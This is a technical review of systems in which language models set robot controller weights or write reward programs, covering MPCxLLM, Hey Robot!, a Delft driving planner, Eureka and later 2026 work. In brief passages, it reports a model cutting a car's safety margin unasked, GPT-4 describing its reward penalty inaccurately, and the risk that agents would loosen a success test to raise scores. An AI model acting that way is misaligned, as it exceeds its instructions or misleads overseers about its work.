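$$c = q_n n^2 + q_v (v - v_{\text{ref}})^2 + q_\alpha \,\Delta\phi^2 + q_{\Delta\delta}\,\Delta\delta^2 + q_{ac}\,a^2$$

where $n$ is the sideways distance from the reference line, $v$ the speed, $\Delta\phi$ the heading error, $\Delta\delta$ the change in steering angle and $a$ the acceleration. MPCxLLM can change the five weights and six other settings.

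| Setting | Range | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on speed error | 0 to 2 | 10 |
| Weight on sideways distance | 0 to 100 | 20 |
| Weight on heading error | 0 to 100 | 7 |
| Weight on acceleration | 0 to 1 | 0.01 |
| Weight on steering changes | 0 to 100 | 0.1 |
| Highest sideways acceleration | 0 to 20 | 10 |
| Lowest acceleration | −20 to 0 | −5 |
| Highest acceleration | 0 to 20 | 5 |
| Lowest speed | −2 to 5 | 1 |
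| Highest speed | −1 to 10 | 5 |
| Track safety margin | 0 to 1.0 | 0.45 |

(The default for the speed weight lies outside its own range, so the published list probably has the 2 and the 10 the wrong way round.)

The lower six rows are hard constraints, except for the safety margin, which is part of one. Baumann and colleagues argue that the controller keeps the car safe because it satisfies its constraints whatever the language model does. That holds for constraints the language model cannot change, but here the permitted range lets it set the margin between the car and the edge of the track to zero, and the controller would then enforce no margin.

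The language model also uses the constraints to give commands. The reference speed is not on the list, so the model changes the car's speed mainly through the speed limits. When told to reverse, it set both the lowest and the highest speed to −1 metre per second. The weight on speed error then hardly matters, because the limits allow no other speed. In the same answer, the model set the boundary margin to 0.1, well below the default in the list, although nobody had asked for the car to drive closer to the walls.

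The researchers demonstrated the two modules together on the physical car by instructing it to drive normally while it was stuck against a wall. DecisionxLLM detected the crash and output an instruction to reverse, and MPCxLLM set the speed limits to −2 and −1. Once the car was free, DecisionxLLM output an instruction to drive normally again, and MPCxLLM set both limits to 1.5. The decision was right despite an error in the reasoning, which classed the car's sideways speed of about 0.1 metres per second as high when the hint puts the threshold at 0.5.

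### What the small models gained

The two local models were Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, with 7 billion, both released in 2024 and small for that time. The team trained them further on answers from GPT-4o, using 626 examples for judging the driving and 150 for changing the settings. It also compressed them by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which cut Qwen2.5's response time on the car's computer from 30.5 seconds to 5.5. That is still slow, because a car moving at 5 metres per second covers more than 27 metres during one answer, and each correction needs two answers, one from each module.

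DecisionxLLM paired 200 recorded situations with eight instructions and tested whether language models could tell if the car was obeying. Qwen2.5 was right in 77.8% of cases at first. Hints and training raised its accuracy to 87.3%, and compressing the model barely lowered it. GPT-4o reached 92.5% with hints alone.

The team tested MPCxLLM in simulation by giving it four instructions and measuring how far the car's behaviour was from each. The last column shows results for the compressed version of Qwen2.5 that runs on the car, with training and hints.

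| Instruction | What the error measures | Default settings | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay as far from the walls as possible | Distance from the centre line | 0.7 m | 0.43 m |
| Drive at 1.25 m/s | Difference in speed | 1.6 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| Reverse at 1 m/s | Difference in speed | 4.6 m/s | 1.3 m/s |
| Reduce jerkiness | Acceleration | 1.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |

The compressed model's average improvement is 46.8%. Baumann and colleagues' headline figure of 52.2% is for the uncompressed model, which would take much longer to answer on the car. Both percentages overstate the system's benefit, because the default controller never received the instructions. It kept driving forwards when the task was to reverse, which explains its error of 4.6. The large gains on speed and reversing therefore show that the model translated the instructions into the right limits. Reducing jerkiness is closer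 to an ordinary tuning problem, and the compressed model made no improvement on it.

The hints made a large difference. Without hints or training, Qwen2.5 improved on the default by only 0.5% on average, and Phi-3-mini made the driving far worse. One hint explains that the lowest speed must be negative for the car to reverse, which is most of the answer to one of the four tests. Baumann and colleagues advise caution with the exact numbers because the results depend on the map and vary between runs.

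### Importance ratings on indoor robots

Choosing a weight such as 0.01 or 300 requires a sense of the units and typical size of each cost term. *Hey Robot!* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) avoids this for a mobile robot that drives among people. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, rates the importance of each term from 0 to 10, and software divides each rating by the average of all the ratings to get the weight. The model can also write a new cost function when the task changes, for instance from following a path to following the nearest person, but it cannot change the collision constraints.

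The team ran sixty simulated trips along a corridor with pedestrians, ten for each of six instructions, and the robot never collided. It averaged 2.49 metres per second when told only to follow the path, 2.55 when told that it was in a factory without people, and 1.41 when told that it was in a hospital. The instruction to drive carefully slowed it to 1.38, but its closest approach to a pedestrian averaged 0.15 metres, compared with 0.22 metres without the instruction. This is probably because the cost function for following a path contains no term for distance from people, so no rating could penalize getting close to them. When the user asked for a distance of at least 1.5 metres, the closest approach averaged 1.16 metres.

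Changing the weights took about three seconds, and producing a new cost function took about seven. GPT-4o-mini nearly always adjusted the weights in the intended direction, but it failed in two of ten attempts at "Be smoother". In those two, it raised the ratings for acceleration and turning but raised the ratings for following the path even more, so dividing by the average left the weights on acceleration and turning no higher than before.

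Related work on indoor robots changes other parts of the system. The planner in *Hey Robot!* assumes that people keep walking at a constant velocity. In the Delft dissertation *Safe and Interaction-Aware Local Motion Planning in Human-Centered Environments*, Knödler (2025), who also worked on that system, develops a planner that predicts how pedestrians will react to the robot's movements. Sethuraman (2026) turns requests such as keeping clear of a shopper in a supermarket into weights for a policy trained beforehand, so no optimizer runs while the robot moves.

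### Six ratings for a car

In June 2026, a team at TU Delft brought the ratings to a simulated car in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, again with GPT-4o-mini. The planner is MPPI, which averages many simulated plans with more weight on the cheap ones. The cost of a plan is

$$S = C_{\text{risk}} + \omega_{\text{path}}\,C_{\text{path}} + \omega_{\text{speed}}\,C_{\text{speed}} + \omega_{\text{angle}}\,C_{\text{angle}} + \omega_{\text{accel}}\,C_{\text{accel}} + \omega_{\text{quick}}\,C_{\text{quick}}$$

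The five weighted terms penalize distance from the reference path, deviation from the reference speed, large steering angles, acceleration and quick steering. The risk term is

$$C_{\text{risk}} = \omega_{\text{soft}}\,P + \omega_{\text{hard}}\,\mathbb{1}(P > 0.05)$$

where $P$ is the estimated probability of hitting any other vehicle, and the second part is a very large fixed penalty that applies once $P$ exceeds 5%. GPT-4o-mini can change $\omega_{\text{soft}}$ but not $\omega_{\text{hard}}$. In spite of its name, the second part is a soft penalty and not a hard constraint, because it only makes a plan very expensive.

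The planner combines the risks from separate vehicles as if they were independent. If three nearby cars each have a 2% chance of a collision, the combined risk is $P = 1 - 0.98^3$, or 5.9%, which is enough to trigger the fixed penalty even though no single car's risk would trigger it.

GPT-4o-mini gives each of the six adjustable weights a whole number $\lambda_i$ from 1 to 10. Software converts the numbers to weights with

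$$\omega_i = \hat{\omega}_i\,\frac{\lambda_i}{\bar{\lambda}}$$

where $\bar{\lambda}$ is the average of the six ratings and $\hat{\omega}_i$ is a nominal weight that engineers tuned by hand: 300 for the path, 100 for risk, 2.2 for speed, 2.0 for steering angle, 0.5 for acceleration and 0.1 for quick steering. These constants take care of the units. The division keeps the overall scale of the cost function roughly steady, which matters because MPPI is sensitive to it. Six ratings of 10 give the same weights as six ratings of 5. (The prompt itself allows ratings from 0, and a 0 for risk would leave only the fixed penalty.)

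Because each rating is divided by the average rating, raising one lowers all the other weights. When a passenger reported feeling dizzy, GPT-4o-mini rated acceleration and quick steering at 7, steering angle at 6 and the other three terms at 5. The average was 5.83, so the weight on risk fell from 100 to 86. When another passenger was very late, the model rated speed at 9 and most of the comfort terms at 2 or 3, and left risk at 5. The average was 4.33, so the weight on risk rose to 115.

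So the hurried passenger's car had the larger weight on collision risk. Relative to speed, risk still had more weight in the dizzy passenger's car, at about 45 to 1, compared with 25 to 1 in the hurried passenger's car. But relative to acceleration, it had less than a third of the weight it had in the hurried passenger's car. Below the 5% threshold, the dizzy passenger's car would therefore be less likely to brake hard to avoid a small risk. The passenger asked for gentle braking, but probably didn't want to accept more collision risk to get it.

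### Confirmation and measured effects

Before the new weights take effect, the passenger reads a short description of the change without numbers or technical terms. For the dizzy passenger, GPT-4o-mini described gentler turns and no sudden acceleration or braking. If the passenger objects, GPT-4o-mini tries again with the whole conversation in its prompt. The planner receives the weights only once the passenger agrees. Passengers can also make further requests while the car drives.

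Confirmation can catch a misunderstood request but not a wrong prediction of how the car will move, because the language model writes the description without simulating the new weights. The team tested eight requests in a simulated merge into a neighbouring lane, and the measurements show that this limitation matters. In the table, each request that begins with "then" follows the one above it in the same conversation.

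| Request | Reference speed | Average speed | Average acceleration | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling dizzy | 10 m/s | 3.33 m/s | 0.25 m/s² | 10.2 s |
| Then: better now, drive normally | 10 m/s | 3.50 m/s | 0.22 m/s² | 10.0 s |
| Super late, be super fast | 15 m/s | 3.53 m/s | 0.27 m/s² | 10.0 s |
| Then: keep it safe, heavy traffic | 15 m/s | 3.48 m/s | 0.24 m/s² | 10.1 s |
| Be conservative | 10 m/s | 3.14 m/s | 0.28 m/s² | 10.4 s |
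| Then: not too slow | 10 m/s | 3.26 m/s | 0.22 m/s² | 10.3 s |
| Running late | 15 m/s | 3.53 m/s | 0.24 m/s² | 10.0 s |
| Then: very late, be quick | 20 m/s | 3.52 m/s | 0.28 m/s² | 10.0 s |

The changes in the ratings nearly all make sense, but the changes in the driving are small. The fastest and slowest average speeds differ by 0.39 metres per second, and the merge always took between 10.0 and 10.4 seconds. Raising the reference speed from 15 to 20 metres per second made no difference. The researchers point out that the surrounding traffic, which was the same in every test, held the car back. That is a fair explanation, but it also means this merge is a weak test of whether passengers would notice the effect of their requests.

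Some results do not fit the Delft team's conclusion that requests for comfort led to less acceleration and slower steering. The car accelerated slightly harder for the dizzy passenger than after the request to drive normally, and it turned the steering faster, at 0.67 radians per second against 0.62. The conservative car accelerated as hard as the one whose passenger was very late. Differences this small may be due to chance, since there is only one figure per request and no measure of spread. But the figures do not show that the dizzy passenger got the gentler ride described in the confirmation.

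The team also tested using the second request of each pair as an objection during confirmation, before the car had acted on the first. The ratings were similar to those from making the two requests one after the other, though the exact numbers differed a little. For the passenger who was super late but wanted to stay safe, the reference speed was 12 metres per second instead of 15.

### Merging from a ramp

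A harder test shows how the weights affect the car's driving when traffic does not hold it back. The car has to merge from a ramp onto a main road while another vehicle does not make room. It should let that vehicle pass and then accelerate to the speed of the traffic.

GPT-4o-mini produced weights from two descriptions of the situation. In the cautious one, safety comes before progress and the car should enter only when there is a clear and safe gap. In the other, the car has already joined the lane, the path ahead is clear and there is no immediate risk of collision.

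| Term | Cautious: rating | Cautious: weight | Path is clear: rating | Path is clear: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 1.24 | 7 | 3.08 |
| Acceleration | 5 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Quick steering | 5 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Steering angle | 5 | 1.88 | 5 | 2.00 |
| Reference path | 6 | 338 | 5 | 300 |
| Collision risk | 8 | 150 | 5 | 100 |

This example uses invented values to show how these weights can change a decision. The planner compares two plans that differ only in speed and risk. Waiting has a speed cost of 2 and no risk, while going has a speed cost of 0.5 and a collision probability of 0.03, which is below the threshold for the fixed penalty.

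| Description | Cost of waiting | Cost of going | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.24 × 2 = 2.5 | 1.24 × 0.5 + 150 × 0.03 = 5.1 | Waiting |
| Path is clear | 3.08 × 2 = 6.2 | 3.08 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.03 = 4.5 | Going |

In this example, going saves 1.5 units of speed cost. Under the cautious weights, the saving is worth a collision probability of up to 1.2%. Under the other weights it is worth up to 4.6%, which is almost the whole range below the threshold. (MPPI would not pick one plan outright, but the cheaper one would dominate.)

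In the simulation, the car with the cautious weights kept its distance and let the other vehicle pass, but was slow to regain speed after merging. The car with the second set of weights accelerated too early and collided.

The Delft team argues that the cost function did not prioritize risk, even before the car had merged, because the description mistakenly ruled out any risk of collision. But GPT-4o-mini had kept the weight on risk at 100, the nominal value that the engineers had tuned for smooth and safe driving. It had also raised the weight on speed by 40% and cut the weight on acceleration by 40%, and with those changes the nominal weight on risk was no longer enough.

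The fixed penalty applied throughout and did not prevent the collision either. The estimated probability may have stayed below 5% until it was too late to brake. Alternatively, every sampled plan may eventually have exceeded the threshold. The penalty would then have been the same for all of them, so it would have cancelled out in MPPI's average and no longer favoured any plan.

In a third run, the team used the cautious weights until the car had merged, then switched to the other weights. The second description was accurate by then, and the car both yielded safely and regained its speed. The language model in this system receives no input from the road, so a person or a separate classifier has to supply the right description at the right moment. The researchers leave safety filters and automatic descriptions from the car's sensors to future work.

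## Writing whole reward programs and searching over them

In the driving planners, engineers write the cost terms and a language model sets the weights. Eureka, which researchers at Nvidia and three universities introduced in October 2023, has GPT-4 write the whole reward function as a Python program, without a preset list of terms or any example rewards. A search procedure then keeps the programs that train the best policies.

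Engineers also design rewards mostly by trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they worked this way, and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal. Eureka automates the cycle of writing a reward, training a policy, looking at what the robot does and editing the reward.

### One round of the search

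Eureka compares rewards using a fitness function, which measures whether the robot did the task and does not depend on the rewards themselves. For a robot arm that has to open a cabinet, the fitness is 1 if the cabinet is open past a set point and 0 otherwise.

Training could use the fitness function directly as the reward, but an arm that starts by moving at random hardly ever opens a cabinet, so nearly every attempt would score 0. As with the drawer in Language to Rewards, the reward also has to pay for getting the gripper to the handle. The search looks for the reward program $R$ that maximizes

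$$F(\mathcal{A}(R))$$

where $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy that the training procedure produces with $R$, and $F$ is the fitness function. One round goes as follows.

1. GPT-4 receives the task in words and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the robot's observations. The code contains the variables a reward can use, such as fingertip positions, but no existing reward.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently of each other. Each program has to return the total reward and also the value of every component.
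3. The training procedure trains one policy with each program that runs.
4. The fitness function scores the policies, and the search picks the program behind the best one.
5. Software converts that program's training record into text, listing the fitness and the value of each component at about ten points during training.
6. GPT-4 receives the program and its record, and writes 16 new programs.

Each task gets five separate searches of five rounds each, so it can take $16 \times 5 \times 5 = 400$ training runs. The output is the program with the highest fitness across all five searches.

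Writing 16 programs at once protects against code that crashes. If each program had a 70% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash only about 0.3% of the time. In practice, for every task, at least one of the first 16 programs ran without crashing.

The prompt for step 6 includes general advice. GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward if the robot almost never succeeds, and rescale, rewrite or drop any component that hardly changes during training. It should also rescale any component that is much larger than the others, which addresses the problem that radians and metres caused in Language to Rewards.

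When Ma and colleagues left out the component values and gave GPT-4 only the fitness scores, the average result on nine tasks fell by 28.6%. They also got better results from two rounds of 16 programs than from a single round of 32.

### An edit to a reward program

In one of the nine tasks, a simulated five-fingered hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. A new target appears whenever the hand succeeds, and the fitness function counts consecutive successes. GPT-4's reward in the first round had a single component,

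$$r = e^{-20d}$$

where $d$ measures how far the object's orientation is from the target, from 0 to 1. The best fitness during training was 9.29.

In the training record for this reward, the component rose to 0.31 early on and then stayed between 0.30 and 0.34, while the hand's number of successes kept climbing. The component probably stayed flat because each success brought a new target, which left the object far from its goal again. The record was misleading because, according to the advice in the prompt, a component this flat is one that training cannot improve.

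GPT-4 kept the component, and in the second round it added a penalty that depends on how fast the object rotates:

$$r = e^{-20d} - p(\omega), \qquad p(\omega) = \begin{cases} e^{-10(\omega - 5)} & \text{if } \omega > 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The fitness rose to 10.43. GPT-4 described the new component as a penalty for large angular velocities, meant to make the spinning more stable, but the formula does not match that description.

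| Rotation speed $\omega$ | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0 |
| 5.01 | 0.90 |
| 5.10 | 0.37 |
| 5.50 | 0.007 |
| 6.00 | 0.00005 |

The penalty removes most of the reward when the object spins slightly faster than the threshold, but practically none when it spins much faster. The higher fitness therefore cannot come from a general preference for slow rotation. It may be partly luck, because the search gave each program only one training run and 10.43 was the best result of the round.

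The search can make progress even when GPT-4's explanation is wrong, because it selects programs by fitness alone. But a person who read only the explanation would have approved a penalty that does not work as intended.

### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten types of robot. Nine tasks came with the simulator and ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. The other twenty, from a benchmark for two-handed manipulation, included stacking blocks, opening a bottle and throwing an object from one hand to the other. The researchers who designed the tasks had also written rewards for them.

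The paper's main result is that Eureka outperformed these expert rewards on 83% of the tasks, though that figure seems to include ties. Eureka matched or exceeded the expert reward on all nine of the simulator's tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

The average improvement was 52% on a normalized scale,

$$\text{score} = \frac{F_{\text{method}} - F_{\text{sparse}}}{|F_{\text{expert}} - F_{\text{sparse}}|}$$

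where $F_{\text{sparse}}$ is the result of training on the fitness function directly. A score of 1 equals the expert reward, so the average score was 1.52. Before averaging, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3, which keeps extreme cases from dominating. One of Eureka's rewards for opening the cabinet scored 11.98, for example, and would count as 3.

The comparison favours the experts in one way and Eureka in another. The settings of the training procedure had been tuned to work well with the expert rewards, and the team left them unchanged. On the other hand, Eureka's reward was the winner among up to 400 candidates, chosen with the same fitness function that later graded it. The experts' rewards went through no such selection in this study. Eureka's first-round rewards were on average worse than the experts', so much of the advantage came from the search. (GPT-3.5,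 a weaker model, did worse than GPT-4 but still matched or beat the experts on most of the nine tasks.)

Eureka can also start from a reward written by an expert. On every task where the team tried this, the result was better than both the expert's reward and the one Eureka wrote from scratch. One round of edits raised the success rate for pouring from a kettle into a bucket from 11% to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter for a task but are worse at combining them into a reward.

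Eureka's rewards also resembled the experts' less on harder tasks. A few were negatively correlated with the expert reward but still trained better policies. The researchers take this as evidence that Eureka can discover new principles of reward design.

At least one of these examples looks more like a harmless coding mistake than a principle. A reward for the hand that turns an object had a correlation of −0.26 and a normalized score of 1.45. It compares the object's orientation with the target using a number that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for half a turn away, but its formula gives the same reward for both. Training probably worked anyway because the simulator can write every orientation in two ways, as four numbers or as the same four with their signs reversed. The formula gives the highest reward when the object reaches the target and its orientation is written with the signs reversed.

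### Free-form programs against a fixed menu

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with their own version of Language to Rewards, which uses a fixed menu of reward terms. Language to Rewards did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole or a ball, but far worse on the two-handed tasks, where the robot has 40 or 52 action dimensions.

Eureka was already ahead after the first round, when both methods had tried the same number of rewards, so its advantage did not come only from the later rounds.

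The kettle task shows what the menu could not express. For two-handed tasks, it had three functions, which bring two things together, move them apart or align their orientations. All terms had equal weight. GPT-4's program for the kettle called the first function six times:

| What should come together | |
|---|---|
| Kettle handle | Bucket handle |
| Kettle spout | Bucket handle |
| Left palm | Bucket handle |
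| Left thumb | Bucket handle |
| Right palm | Kettle handle |
| Right thumb | Kettle handle |

This program succeeded 7% of the time. The first two lines conflict, because the handle and the spout of a rigid kettle cannot both be at the bucket's handle. The expert's reward pays for moving the spout towards the bucket only once the fingers of both hands are close to their handles. A free-form program can contain a condition like this, but the menu had no function for one. (The condition was not enough by itself, since the expert's reward succeeded only 11% of the time.)

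It is less clear whether the result applies to menus in general. The team designed this menu itself and based its terms on parts of the expert rewards where it could, which should have helped. But the prompt mistakenly described the function that moves two things apart as making them "get closer to each other", which may have hurt. The original menu was also meant for MPC with a user's corrections, whereas here the terms were used as training rewards and nobody corrected them.

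An engineer could have added a function with a condition for the kettle, and then another for the next task. Eureka removes that work, but it also lets GPT-4 write reward terms that no engineer would have included in a predefined set, such as a speed penalty that vanishes at high speed.

### Spinning a pen

The best-known demonstration is a simulated hand that spins a pen between its fingers, which Ma and colleagues say no simulated hand had done before. First, Eureka found a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and training with that reward produced a policy. The policy then trained further with the same reward, but on a fixed sequence of target orientations that made up one cycle of the trick. Whenever the pen reached one orientation, the next became the target.

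After both stages, the hand could spin the pen for many cycles in a row. A policy trained only on the first stage could not complete a single cycle, and neither could one trained on the sequence from the start. GPT-4's reward formula was therefore only part of the solution, which also relied on people to divide the task into stages and choose the sequence of orientations. The team left the simulator's physics unchanged for this task but did not test the policy on a physical hand.

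### What the method needs

The search depends on the fitness function more than on the instruction. The benchmark describes one door task as opening a closed door, but the task's name refers to closing a door. Its fitness function gives a point when the two handles are near each other. However GPT-4 interprets the description, the search will keep the rewards that bring the handles together.

A fitness function can also leave out things that people care about. The one for the running humanoid measured only forward progress. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the training statistics with comments from a person who had watched the robot run. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16, and the humanoid learned a steadier but slightly slower gait. A large majority of 20 students preferred it to the gait from the ordinary search. The ordinary search selects for speed, so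 it would have rejected this reward.

The method also needs a simulator that can run many robots in parallel, and much more computing than a planner does. A single search of five rounds took up to a day on eight A100 graphics cards, and the full procedure includes five such searches. Language-model fees are a small part of the cost. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), reports that one run of Eurekaverse, a related system that writes training environments instead of rewards, costs about 15 dollars in language-model fees and occupies eight graphics cards for about 24 hours.

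Only the trained policy goes onto the robot, so people can use the reward to instruct it only before deployment. A passenger in the Delft car can ask for gentler driving during the ride, but the owner of a robot trained with Eureka would have to retrain it to get a similar change.

Such a policy may fail on a real robot, because a reward can favour motions that work only in the simulator. DrEureka, a 2024 follow-up by several of the same researchers, has the language model also choose how to randomize the simulator's physics during training. Varying friction or mass, for example, keeps a policy from depending on exact values that the real world will not match. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENPIRE* that DrEureka makes all its revisions in simulation and puts the policy on a robot only after the revisions have stopped. Any instruction about safe motion therefore has to go into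 the prompt at the start, because results from the hardware are not used to correct the reward.

### Keeping more of the search

Each prompt in Eureka's search includes only the best program from the previous round and its record, so GPT-4 doesn't see the results of the other 15 programs. Even if a round goes badly, the next one builds on its best program. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RF-Agent* that such a greedy search settles too early on one kind of reward.

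RF-Agent keeps every reward program in a tree. Each node stores a program, the idea behind it, its fitness and its training record, and its children are edited versions of it. To choose which program to edit next, the search starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_{\text{parent}} + 1)}{N}} + v\right)$$

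Here $Q$ reflects the fitness of the program and its descendants, $N$ is the number of times the search has visited the program, and $v$ comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. The factor $\lambda$ shrinks as the search goes on.

Suppose one program has a scaled fitness of 0.8 after six visits, another has 0.5 after one visit, and their parent has had eight visits. The table leaves out $v$ and shows how the choice changes.

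| | Six visits, fitness 0.8 | One visit, fitness 0.5 | Search picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1.23 | 1.55 | The program with one visit |
| Late, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.89 | 0.71 | The program with six visits |

The search first tries programs it has little information about, then concentrates on those that have worked. The estimate $v$ is meant for hard tasks, where nearly all early programs have a fitness of zero and $Q$ gives no guidance. GPT-4's mistaken account of its speed penalty is a reason to be cautious about such estimates, and their influence in RF-Agent shrinks as $\lambda$ does.

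The language model can edit a program in five ways. It can change the program's structure, adjust its parameters, borrow components from the best programs elsewhere in the tree, reason about the series of edits that led to it, or deliberately write something different. Gao and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier language-model methods on 17 tasks from the two collections that Eureka used.

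### Agents that improve how they write rewards

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the search to the program that writes the rewards. A hyperagent is software built around a language model whose parameters stay fixed. One part does the task, and another edits the software and can also rewrite itself. An archive keeps earlier versions so that later ones can branch from any of them.

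In the robot experiment, the agents practised writing rewards that train a simulated four-legged robot to walk forward. For the test, they had to write a reward for raising the robot's torso as high as possible, a task they had not practised. The table gives the median of five runs.

| Who or what wrote the reward | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The agent before any improvement | 0.060 | |
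| Agents without an archive of earlier versions | 0.116 | 0 to 0.348 |
| Agents that could not change how they improve | 0.213 | 0.180 to 0.348 |
| Agents with an improvement procedure customized by hand | 0.348 | 0.305 to 0.385 |
| Hyperagents | 0.372 | 0.355 to 0.436 |
| A default reward that directly optimizes the test score | 0.348 | |

With the hand-customized procedure, the agents often wrote rewards that made the robot stand as tall as it could. The hyperagents' rewards almost always made it jump, which takes the torso higher. Standing tall is a local optimum because a robot at full height has to bend its legs before it can jump, and bending them lowers a reward based on height alone. The default reward scored no higher than 0.348, even though it optimizes the quantity that the test measures. The same number appears four times in the table, so it is probably what a robot scores by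 standing tall.

The difference between the hyperagents and the hand-customized procedure is not statistically significant, so the jumping is stronger evidence than the scores. Some of the improvement over the first version also came from fixing a basic error. The starting agent's rewards often failed to compile because they used nonexistent variables. Over 100 rounds, the hyperagents built up notes on which variables were valid and how to scale rewards, and the compilation failures disappeared.

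### Rewards that suit one phase of training

Eureka trains with one reward from start to finish. But a reward that helps early in training can be wrong for a policy that has nearly learned the task. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study when one can tell which reward is better. They pause training, copy the policy for each candidate reward, train each copy briefly and compare the results on the same measure of success.

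On the cabinet task, these comparisons were unreliable early in training. A weak policy does not reach the situations where the rewards differ, so the ranking is mostly noise or favours the reward that suits a weak policy. The ranking became stable later, at a point that depended on the task and on how long the copies trained.

This suggests training with an easy reward first and then switching to one closer to the real task. The table compares that schedule with using the later reward from the start. The figures are the highest success scores during training, averaged over eight runs.

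| Source of the candidate rewards | No warm-up | Short warm-up, then switch |
|---|---|---|
| Designed by the researchers | 0.215 | 0.389 |
| Language model, lightly curated | 0.145 | 0.207 |
| Language model, minimally filtered | 0.211 | 0.639 |

With the researchers' own rewards, doubling the warm-up removed most of the gain, leaving a score of 0.233. Wu and colleagues found no schedule that was best for every set of rewards, and results varied a lot between runs. Policies also lost much of what they had learned by the end of training. The score fell from a peak of 0.215 to 0.022 with no warm-up, and from 0.389 to 0.163 with the short warm-up. Eureka grades each policy by its best point during training, so its scores would not show a decline like this.

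### Writing the test of success from real recordings

In all of these systems, people supply the fitness function. ENPIRE, a 2026 project at Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, instead has coding agents write the test of success for real two-armed robots. The agents, all running 2026 models, were Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6.

A person records a few minutes of successes and failures, labels them, and specifies how accurate and fast the success test has to be. The agent then writes the test as a program that outputs 1 for success and 0 for failure, and keeps revising it against the labelled recordings. For example, to tell whether a zip tie is fastened, one agent's program finds the strap and the head of the tie in two camera images and checks that the strap passes through the head. The second camera prevents mistakes that a single view would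 allow, and the check takes less than 150 milliseconds. For inserting a pin into a hole, the program combines the camera's view of the alignment with the depth of the pin and the force on the gripper.

Once the program is accurate enough, it is frozen and becomes the reward for the next stage. The agents then improve the robot's policy on the real hardware, using any training method they choose, and the program scores every attempt. If the agents could still edit the program, they might raise their scores by making it easier to satisfy.

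Xiao and colleagues report a 99% success rate on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting a zip tie, counting an episode as a success if the robot completes the task within eight retries. A policy that succeeded in only 44% of independent attempts would also reach 99% in eight tries. Xiao and colleagues reasonably argue that recovering from a failed attempt is a skill in its own right, but the 99% figure does not measure the chance of success on the first try.

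In a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, all three agents succeeded in simulation by writing control code, but two of them failed on the physical robot.

A test written from a few minutes of video can misjudge situations the video doesn't show. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark of 13 detectors that use vision-language models to judge whether a robot succeeded. The best had a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. ENPIRE's tests are programs specialized for one task each and may well be more accurate, but the main evidence for that is still the labelled recordings.

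### Code that runs and policies that fail

A training setup specifies a reward, what the robot observes, which actions it can take and when an attempt ends. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) had language models write all of these from a description of the task. The study appeared in November 2026 and used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were no longer the newest models by then.

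The table shows results for two coding agents and for ARPG, the researchers' own system. Each cell gives the number of attempts out of ten in which the code ran, followed by the number in which the trained policy did the task.

| Task | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.2 | ARPG, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 10, 10 | 6, 6 | 10, 10 |
| Four-legged robot walks | 9, 0 | 8, 4 | 9, 9 |
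| Humanoid walks | 9, 0 | 5, 1 | 7, 4 |
| Arm reaches a position | 10, 3 | 3, 2 | 9, 9 |
| Arm lifts an object | 9, 0 | 6, 0 | 9, 4 |

Claude Code almost always produced code that ran, but none of its policies could walk or lift. Je-Gal and colleagues looked at the failed setups by hand and found rewards in which the main goal had almost disappeared behind conditions and penalties. This is one of Claude Code's rewards for the four-legged robot:

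$$\begin{aligned} r = {} & 2.0\,v\,h\,u + 0.8\,u + 0.5\,h + 0.4\,z \\ & - 0.3\,|v_{\text{side}}| - 0.5\,|v_{\text{up}}| - 0.4\,j - 4.0\,\ell - 5.0\,e \end{aligned}$$

Here $v$ is the forward speed, and the terms $h$, $u$ and $z$ reward the right heading, an upright body and the right height. The other terms penalize moving sideways or up and down, jumping ($j$), a low body ($\ell$) and ending the attempt early ($e$).

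Each term is reasonable by itself, but multiplying the speed by the heading and the uprightness causes a problem. As an invented example, suppose that $h$, $u$ and $z$ are all 1 for a robot that stands still in the right pose. A robot that has just begun to learn stumbles forward at 0.5 metres per second, with $h$ and $u$ at 0.5 and $z$ at 1.

| Behaviour | Reward for speed | Reward for posture | Total before penalties |
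|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Stumbling forward | 2.0 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| Stumbling forward, if speed counted by itself | 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.05 | 2.05 |

Standing still earns more than a clumsy first attempt at walking, and the penalties widen the gap. If speed counted by itself, stumbling would earn more than standing still, at least before the penalties, so training would encourage further attempts. The humanoid's reward had the same structure, with penalties of 8 for a low body and for ending early.

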